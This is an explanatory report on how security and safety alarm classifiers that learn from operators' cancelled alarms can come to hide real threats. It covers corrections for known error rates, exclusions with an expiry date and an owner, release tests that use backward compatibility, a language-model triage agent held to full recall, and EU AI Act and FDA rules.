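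The airport aimed to put a test into 2.9% of bags, so an officer had to examine about 3,400 bags to see 100 tests. At the same rate, an operator with 1,000 alarms would get 29 tests. If only ten of the alarms were real, the tests would also make threats nearly four times as common, which may keep operators more alert. But the company has to keep the tests out of its training data. Labeling them "real" would raise the share of real alarms in that data from 1% to 3.8%, so the classifier would overestimate how often alarms are real, while labeling them "false alarm" would train it to classify attacks as false alarms.

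Tests sent straight to the operator can include only threats that somebody has thought of, and they can't reveal events that the classifier has silenced. Covert tests can reveal silenced events because they start before the detector. For example, a company could have its own staff copy dummy files to an outside address and check whether an alarm appears. Engineers could also run the same staged thefts through an update before releasing it. Each staged theft takes time to set up, and an alarm shows only that the system still catches thefts like that one.

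### Correcting for known error rates

If an engineer knows how often operators make mistakes, they can correct for them without finding the individual wrong labels. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *e* the share of real ones that operators cancel and *f* the share of false ones that they confirm. The share labelled "real" is *q* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), so:

***p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *e* − *f*)**

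*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applies the same idea during training. It puts the error rates into a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. The method uses this table to adjust the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that a model trained on the wrong labels learns roughly what it would have learned from the right ones. The correction itself takes no operator time, but measuring the error rates does, because they have to come from audits or test threats.

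It also requires every real event to have the same chance of a mistaken cancellation. The earlier example of 1,000 alarms, in which operators cancelled two of ten real ones, shows what happens otherwise. With *e* at 20% and *f* at zero, the correction divides each observed share by 0.8:

| | Truly real | Corrected, mistakes spread evenly | Corrected, both mistakes on logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown programs | 4% | 3.2% / 0.8 = 4% | 4% / 0.8 = 5% |
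| Logins from a new place | 0.25% | 0.2% / 0.8 = 0.25% | 0% / 0.8 = 0% |

When the mistakes are spread evenly, the correction recovers the true shares exactly. When both mistakes fall on the logins, the correction leaves the incorrect estimate for logins at zero and raises the other estimate, which was already right. The overall error rate of 20% is correct in both cases.

Operators' mistakes probably depend on how harmless an event looks. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that the chance of a wrong label often depends on the example itself, which a single error rate per class ignores. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that even small amounts of such noise can lower accuracy significantly, and that methods for reducing the harm generally fail on real data. But the harmful noise in that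 study targeted the examples whose true labels were clearest, while operators are more likely to get the unclear ones wrong, so the size of the accuracy loss may be different for alarms.

Wrong labels are also harder to correct for rare attacks. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that loss correction usually helps with examples that appear many times in the training data, but has a substantial chance of failing on those that appear only a few times. If operators cancelled the alarms for 20 of 100 near-identical thefts, the other 80 labels would still show the pattern. An attack that sets off only one alert, like the cryptocurrency mining in the Illinois data, has no other labels to make up for a mistake.

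Separate error rates for each group would help, if the company can measure them. To test one group, it could insert 100 staged logins with stolen passwords and count how many the operators cancel. If they cancel 60, *e* is 60% for that group, and each confirmed login counts as two and a half. If they cancel all 100, the formula would divide by zero, because 1 − *e* is zero. The operators' labels then contain no information about stolen accounts in that group, and the company has to investigate a sample of the logins some other way.

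## Limits on what an update may change

Audits and corrections help a company find wrong labels. Until it finds them, it can limit the damage they do by deciding in advance what an update may change.

### Ranking alarms without deleting them

A company can keep the detector's weights, rules and threshold fixed and let only a second model, which ranks alarms, learn from cancellations. The second model can change only the order in which operators see the alarms. In the backup example, the theft from FS-2 still scores 0.62 and raises an alarm, but the ranking model puts that alarm near the bottom of the queue because it closely resembles one an operator cancelled a week earlier.

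That helps only if somebody reaches the bottom of the queue. If the company gets 1,000 alarms a day and its operators can review 400, nobody reviews the lowest 600, which has the same effect as deleting them. The operators could instead take 360 from the top and 40 at random from the other 640, which gives each low-ranked alarm a 1 in 16 chance of review. If all 20 of a year's upload thefts rank low, the chance that operators review at least one is 1 − (15/16)^20, or about 72%. Reviewing 400 alarms a day at random would have caught about eight of the 20, so the ranking makes this kind of theft harder to catch. The company has to hope that the ranking makes up for this by bringing other attacks to the top.

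Even so, ranking alarms is safer than closing them. If a customer later reports stolen files, an investigator can find the alarm, see that the model ranked it low and look for others like it. Engineers can also discard the ranking model without losing any alarms. But a model that only ranks leaves every alarm open, whereas AACT saved work by closing 61% of Sophos's alarms. A company could compromise by letting the model close most kinds of alarm but not those for the few events it must not miss.

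A fixed detector also keeps its blind spots and gains new ones as attackers and ordinary activity change. Engineers will have to update it eventually, preferably using evidence other than cancellations, such as investigated thefts and staged attacks.

### Exclusions with a scope, an owner and an end date

If the exclusion for the nightly backup names the server, the account and the provider's address, the theft from FS-2 still sets off an alarm. If the engineer also limits the exclusion to between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m., so does a theft that uses the provider's address in the afternoon. If the IT department then moves the backup to 3 a.m., the false alarm comes back and someone has to edit the rule. That is a nuisance, but when an exclusion fails, it should cause false alarms rather than hide real events.

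Limiting an exclusion's scope doesn't help against a thief who copies the files at 2:10 a.m. to storage rented from the same provider, or when the reason for the exclusion goes away. Dhananjeyan and U describe a SigmaHQ rule that raises an alarm when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of its Defender antivirus software. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded accounts whose names end in "$", which belong to machines rather than people, because Defender removes and re-adds its own tasks during upgrades. The maintainer wrote this reason into the rule, but neither the rule nor the repository gives a condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

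Dhananjeyan and U point out that when a rule gets noisy, someone has the task of adding an exclusion, but no one has the task of removing it later. Removal also takes more knowledge, because it requires knowing what the exclusion was for, whether that activity still goes on and whether anything now depends on it. The average SigmaHQ rule had gained fewer than 0.1 net exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026. Since August 2024 the rule format has also allowed central filters, which apply one exclusion to many rules. Reviewers can find these exclusions more easily, but a mistake in one affects every rule it covers.

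With an expiry date, an exclusion ends by default and the alarms return unless someone renews the exclusion. Each exclusion also needs a named owner who decides whether to renew it. If the owner has left the company, the returning alarms will make it obvious that the exclusion has no owner.

Renewing exclusions takes considerable work. A company with 200 exclusions that expire every 90 days has about 800 renewals a year, which take 135 hours at ten minutes each. With yearly expiry, it has 200 renewals, which take 33 hours. It makes sense for broad exclusions to expire sooner than narrow ones.

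Owners may also renew an exclusion without checking it, which makes it permanent again. To prevent this, the company could turn the excluded alarms back on for a week before each renewal. In the earlier group of 1,000 uploads a year, 20 of them thefts, one week would produce about 19 alarms and a 32% chance that at least one is a theft. Four such weeks a year would raise the chance to 78% and produce about 76 alarms instead of 1,000. Operators would still have to recognise the theft.

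A model's weights contain no separate rule that can be set to expire. The nearest equivalent is to retrain the model without old cancellations, but training only on recent data has its own problems.

### Reviewing an update and undoing it

Each update also needs an owner who approves it and keeps the old version, along with the labels, threshold and exclusions used to make the new one. Otherwise, engineers can't remove a bad batch of cancellations and rebuild the model.

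After a rollback, someone also has to run the old version over the stored logs to find what the faulty one missed. The company therefore has to keep its logs for at least as long as a fault might go unnoticed.

Reviewers also need to know what an update has changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. He discusses "update cards" that list new performance figures, changes in the training data and known limits, but he doubts that they would help a user interpret a particular output, and maintaining them would probably be impractical if updates came every other day. This is a good reason to update less often. AACT's counts refresh every five minutes, which is too often for anyone to review each change, but engineers could cap how far the counts move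 a score in one day.

A more direct approach is to run the old and updated classifiers side by side for a few weeks, act on an alarm from either, and review every event on which they disagree. The work this takes depends on how often they disagree.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured the risks of updating models that predict which weeks will bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They had about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people. They split each of their four datasets into six periods and compared four ways of updating a logistic regression. "Arbitrariness" here means how much models retrained on resampled data disagree about the same patient.

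| Training data at each update | Average AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all earlier periods | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All earlier periods | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Training only on the latest period was barely better than never updating, so keeping only the newest cancellations may be a poor way to make old ones expire.

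Bilionis and colleagues found that up to 7% of predictions flipped between one model version and the next, and the overall AUC didn't always reflect this instability. They took their labels from glucose sensors, so mistaken cancellations didn't cause the flips. The models were weak (an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance), so many patients were probably close to the threshold. A better detector should flip fewer predictions. At a flip rate of 1%, a company that scores 10,000 events a month would have 100 disagreements to review, which would take about 17 hours.

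### A release test

Before the side-by-side run, engineers can test the new version on real events that the company already knows about.

1. **Collect the events.** They include confirmed alarms, thefts that customers reported, misses found by audits and staged attacks. Engineers should store the original records, because a new version may use different features, and keep all of them out of the training data.
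2. **Set up both versions as they would run.** This means including the thresholds, the exclusions and any triage model, since each of these can stop an alarm.
3. **Run every event through both versions** and count what each one catches.
4. **Investigate the newly missed events**, which are those that only the old version caught.
5. **Reject the update if it has lost any.** If it passes, run both versions on an ordinary month to see whether the new one reduces false alarms enough to be worth releasing.

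Here is an invented result for 200 stored events:

| | New version raises an alarm | New version is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Old version raises an alarm | 170 | 10 |
| Old version is silent | 15 | 5 |

Recall has risen from 180 out of 200 (90%) to 185 (92.5%). An engineer who checked only recall would release the new version, even though it misses ten attacks that the old version detected.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, propose two measures that bring out such losses. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's mistakes that the old one also made. For the 200 events, these are:

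**trust compatibility = 170 / 180 = 94%**

**error compatibility = 5 / 15 = 33%**

Two thirds of the new version's misses are ones the old version did not make. The error measure is useful when a model is already very accurate, because trust compatibility can then stay close to 100% even if nearly all the remaining mistakes are new.

There is reason to reject a version that catches five more attacks if the ten events it loses are all upload thefts. Those losses may be the first sign of a silenced group, and they will continue after the release. The cost rule would favour releasing the version if the stored events were representative and all misses were equally bad. Rejecting the update only delays its benefit until engineers have repaired it.

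### What wrong labels do to an update

Srivastava and colleagues tested what happens when an update adds more data but some of the new labels are wrong. In one experiment, a language model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers trained the new version on four times as many reviews as the old one, but flipped some of the labels on reviews that mentioned comedy. When they flipped between 40% and 47% of those labels, the new version was more accurate on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedy reviews. At 47%, comedy reviews made up 59.5% of the reviews that only the old version got right, compared with 20% when no labels were wrong.

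Mistaken cancellations concentrated in one group of events could have the same effect. Checking recall separately for "thefts" and "password attacks" would miss the problem if it affected only thefts by night-time upload. The list of newly missed events can reveal such a group even if nobody thought to check for it, as long as the stored set includes some correctly labelled events from that group.

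Another experiment shows why the test should cover the whole system. A finance department uses software to read receipts, then checks company names against a list of known fakes such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. The researchers retrained the reading software on a larger dataset in which 25% of the labels for certain similar characters, such as "o" and "0", were swapped. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. By their estimate, the chance of misreading "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%, and the chance of misreading "Nlke", spelled with a lowercase L, rose from 55% to 86%. As a result, the same list would catch fewer fakes than before.

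Accuracy on the capital letter Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not changed any of its labels. Engineers who retest only the kinds of event that operators recently cancelled could therefore miss a drop in accuracy on other kinds.

### When the test is too strict

Retraining can make a classifier miss events it used to catch, even when the new labels are correct. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regressions on the same credit-risk data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Each model was about 70.5% accurate, but on average the second model in a pair got wrong 5.5% of the cases the first got right.

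If a detector lost events at that 5.5% rate, independently of one another, the chance that it kept all 180 would be 0.945^180, or about 1 in 26,000, so the company would reject almost every update. At a loss rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 84%. A detector that gives clear scores to most attacks may come closer to the lower rate, but a company should measure its loss rate by retraining on unchanged data before adopting the rule.

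Starting from the old version's weights is better than retraining many times and releasing the first version that passes. Srivastava and colleagues found that starting from the old weights consistently improved both accuracy and compatibility. Repeated retraining weakens the test, because with enough attempts a version can pass by luck.

They also tested a penalty for new mistakes, proposed in earlier work. If *L* is the ordinary loss on an example, training uses:

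**(1 + λ) × *L* if the old version got the example right, and *L* if it didn't**

With λ = 2, a mistake on something the old version got right counts three times as much as other mistakes. In an image-recognition test with wrong labels, this improved accuracy and compatibility, but the groups with the wrong labels often still did worse than the rest. The penalty also doesn't protect a correct alarm that an operator cancelled. If the operator cancelled the alarm for a real theft, the training label is "false alarm", so the old version's alarm counts as a mistake.

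The company could also raise an alarm whenever either version does. This would catch every event that the old version caught, but it would keep all of the old version's false alarms, which defeats the purpose of learning from cancellations. Hatherley notes a milder form of this trade-off, in which more compatible updates tend to improve a model less. He adds that compatibility is hard to measure where the right answer is disputed, as with sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test.

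### A system that requires recall of 1.0

*REFINE* turns operators' practice into written instructions for a language-model agent, and it includes a similar test in its training. The agent must catch every threat in a set of 100 past alarms when it follows the instructions. Among the versions that pass, the system chooses the one that closes the most false alarms.

A language model first drafts instructions from all 100 alarms. It then revises the instructions using batches of five alarms, giving priority to threats that the current version misses. Each batch allows up to three revisions. The system discards any revision that misses a threat in its batch and tests the best of the rest on all 100 alarms. If no version catches every threat before the computing budget runs out, all alarms go to people.

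In one run, eight of 100 alarms about programs reading stored login details were real threats. A new rule for trusted programs raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but made the classifier miss two of the eight threats. A later version reached 94% but missed one threat, which involved a program with a valid signature but no identifying information. The system rejected that version in favor of one that was 91% accurate and caught all eight.

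The alarms came from a large company's security operations centre. To see how well the instructions worked over time, the researchers tested them on 150 later alarms of each type. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Alarms about | Threats in the first 100 | Threats in the later 150 | Later threats caught | Later harmless alarms closed |
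|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50 | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Access to login details | 8 | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 9 | 5 | 100% | 98% |

Catching every threat in three of the four types is a good result, although five threats are too few to prove much. With suspicious programs, the instructions missed about 12 of the 60 later threats (20%). The same language model without any learned instructions missed about 14 (23%), so the requirement added little protection there. Two other methods of learning instructions, without this requirement, missed 42% and 51%.

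The requirement alone doesn't explain REFINE's advantage. The researchers also selected the most accurate versions produced by ACE, one of the other methods, that had caught all 40 threats in the first set. These versions missed 42.5% of the threats among the later alarms.

REFINE caught all 40 threats in the first set, but its later miss rate was 19%. If the 40 threats had been a fresh random sample, catching all of them would have put the miss rate below 7.2% with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply because the system had used the same threats to write and select its instructions, and because activity can change between the two periods. The researchers acknowledge that zero misses on the first set can't guarantee zero misses later. They plan to check samples of closed alarms and write new instructions as soon as they find a missed threat.

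Like AACT's miss rate, the requirement depends on the operators' decisions. A "threat" in the data is an alarm that an analyst escalated, and REFINE treats disagreements between analysts as differences in standards, not as errors. Instructions can therefore have a measured recall of 1.0 while missing every real threat whose alarm the analysts cancelled, and closing those alarms would raise the measured accuracy. The threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the alarms or labels and excludes attackers who shape their activity to evade the instructions.

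REFINE also rebuilds its test set of difficult cases from the latest period instead of keeping old ones, on the grounds that standards change. For example, an address that once signalled a threat may need no action after the company has blocked it. But any kind of attack that didn't occur in the latest period then disappears from the test. It would be safer to keep each old case until someone records why it no longer matters.

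### Why stored events can't test for an unseen look-alike

A detector that raised an alarm only for the 200 stored events would pass the release test with a recall of 1.0 but catch no future attacks. Real models generalise better than that, but the test can't measure how much better.

In the earlier example of a student holding a pistol low, a gun detector had learned to ignore the dark edge that distinguished the pistol from a phone. The detector would pass the test as long as no stored picture showed a pistol held that way. Staff could stage such a picture so that the test would catch this error, but it would still miss errors that nobody has thought of.

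Storing a real event that resembles harmless ones helps less if their records are identical. If the stored set includes the theft whose record matches those of the nightly backups, an updated classifier can pass only by flagging every backup too. That raises 365 false alarms a year, which, at the costs given earlier, is worse than missing the theft. A rule that rejects any update for missing one real event treats a miss as infinitely worse than a false alarm.

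The company can then add a feature that distinguishes the theft from a backup (such as a list of scheduled backups), accept the false alarms, or remove the theft from the set and record that it has decided to miss such thefts. The last option is uncomfortable, but the company at least makes that decision knowingly.

The right safeguard also depends on how the system learns:

| How the system learns | Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Failure that remains |
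|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Release test on stored real events | Losing alarms for stored attacks | Losing alarms for attacks with no stored example |
| Raising the threshold | The same test, and rescoring of old logs after a rollback | Losing stored attacks with low scores | Unfamiliar attacks that score just below the new threshold |
| Writing an exclusion | Narrow scope, expiry date and named owner | Broad or forgotten exclusions | Attacks that meet every condition, and renewals without a check |
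| Storing cancelled alarms | Expiry of each tag and of the tags copied from it | One mistaken tag hiding similar alarms for years | Look-alikes that arrive before the tag expires |
| Training a triage model | Permission to rank alarms but not close them | Alarms disappearing from the record | Alarms ranked too low for anyone to review |
| Learning written instructions | Recall of 1.0 on past alarms, with people as the fallback | Releasing instructions that miss a known threat | Later threats, and threats that operators cancelled |

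### Legal duties, guidance and voluntary standards

The closest legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act, and it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk and that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. According to paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, developers must remove the risk that biased outputs affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loop with "appropriate mitigation measures".

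An alarm classifier seems to fit this description if the events it stays silent on get no labels. But the paragraph doesn't require a release test, an expiry date or any minimum recall, and it makes backup and fail-safe plans optional. Paragraph 5 calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which could cover an attacker who sets off harmless alarms to train a system to stay silent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. One uncertainty for alarm systems is whether "continue to learn" includes a product that the vendor retrains in-house and ships as a new version.

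As of October 2026, these duties don't yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies among the reasons.

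Many alarm systems will probably fall outside the high-risk rules even then, although a hospital warning system can qualify as part of a medical device, and a gas-leak alarm as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Under the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as such safety components, so most of the network detectors described here would be exempt on that ground. A gun detector in a school doesn't clearly match any listed use, since the entries on education cover matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams.

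The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for efficiency or convenience don't qualify. A vendor might argue that its triage model only saves operators time, even though a wrong closure can hide a danger. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. These can help companies interpret the law, but they don't create new duties.

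In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes to it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Submitting a plan is optional, and the FDA's guidance on what to put in one is not legally binding. A manufacturer could include a release test and promise to withhold any version that fails it. Bilionis and colleagues point out that few approved AI devices report any retraining after release, so there is little experience to go on.

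Refineries and chemical plants have alarm standards, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Under these standards, an operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time before it returns automatically.

Shelving works well for a condition that lasts. If the pressure in a tank is still too high when the shelving period ends, the alarm sounds again. But a theft that starts and finishes while its alarm is shelved won't trigger the alarm later, so a security team that uses shelving also has to check the logs from the hours when the alarm was hidden.
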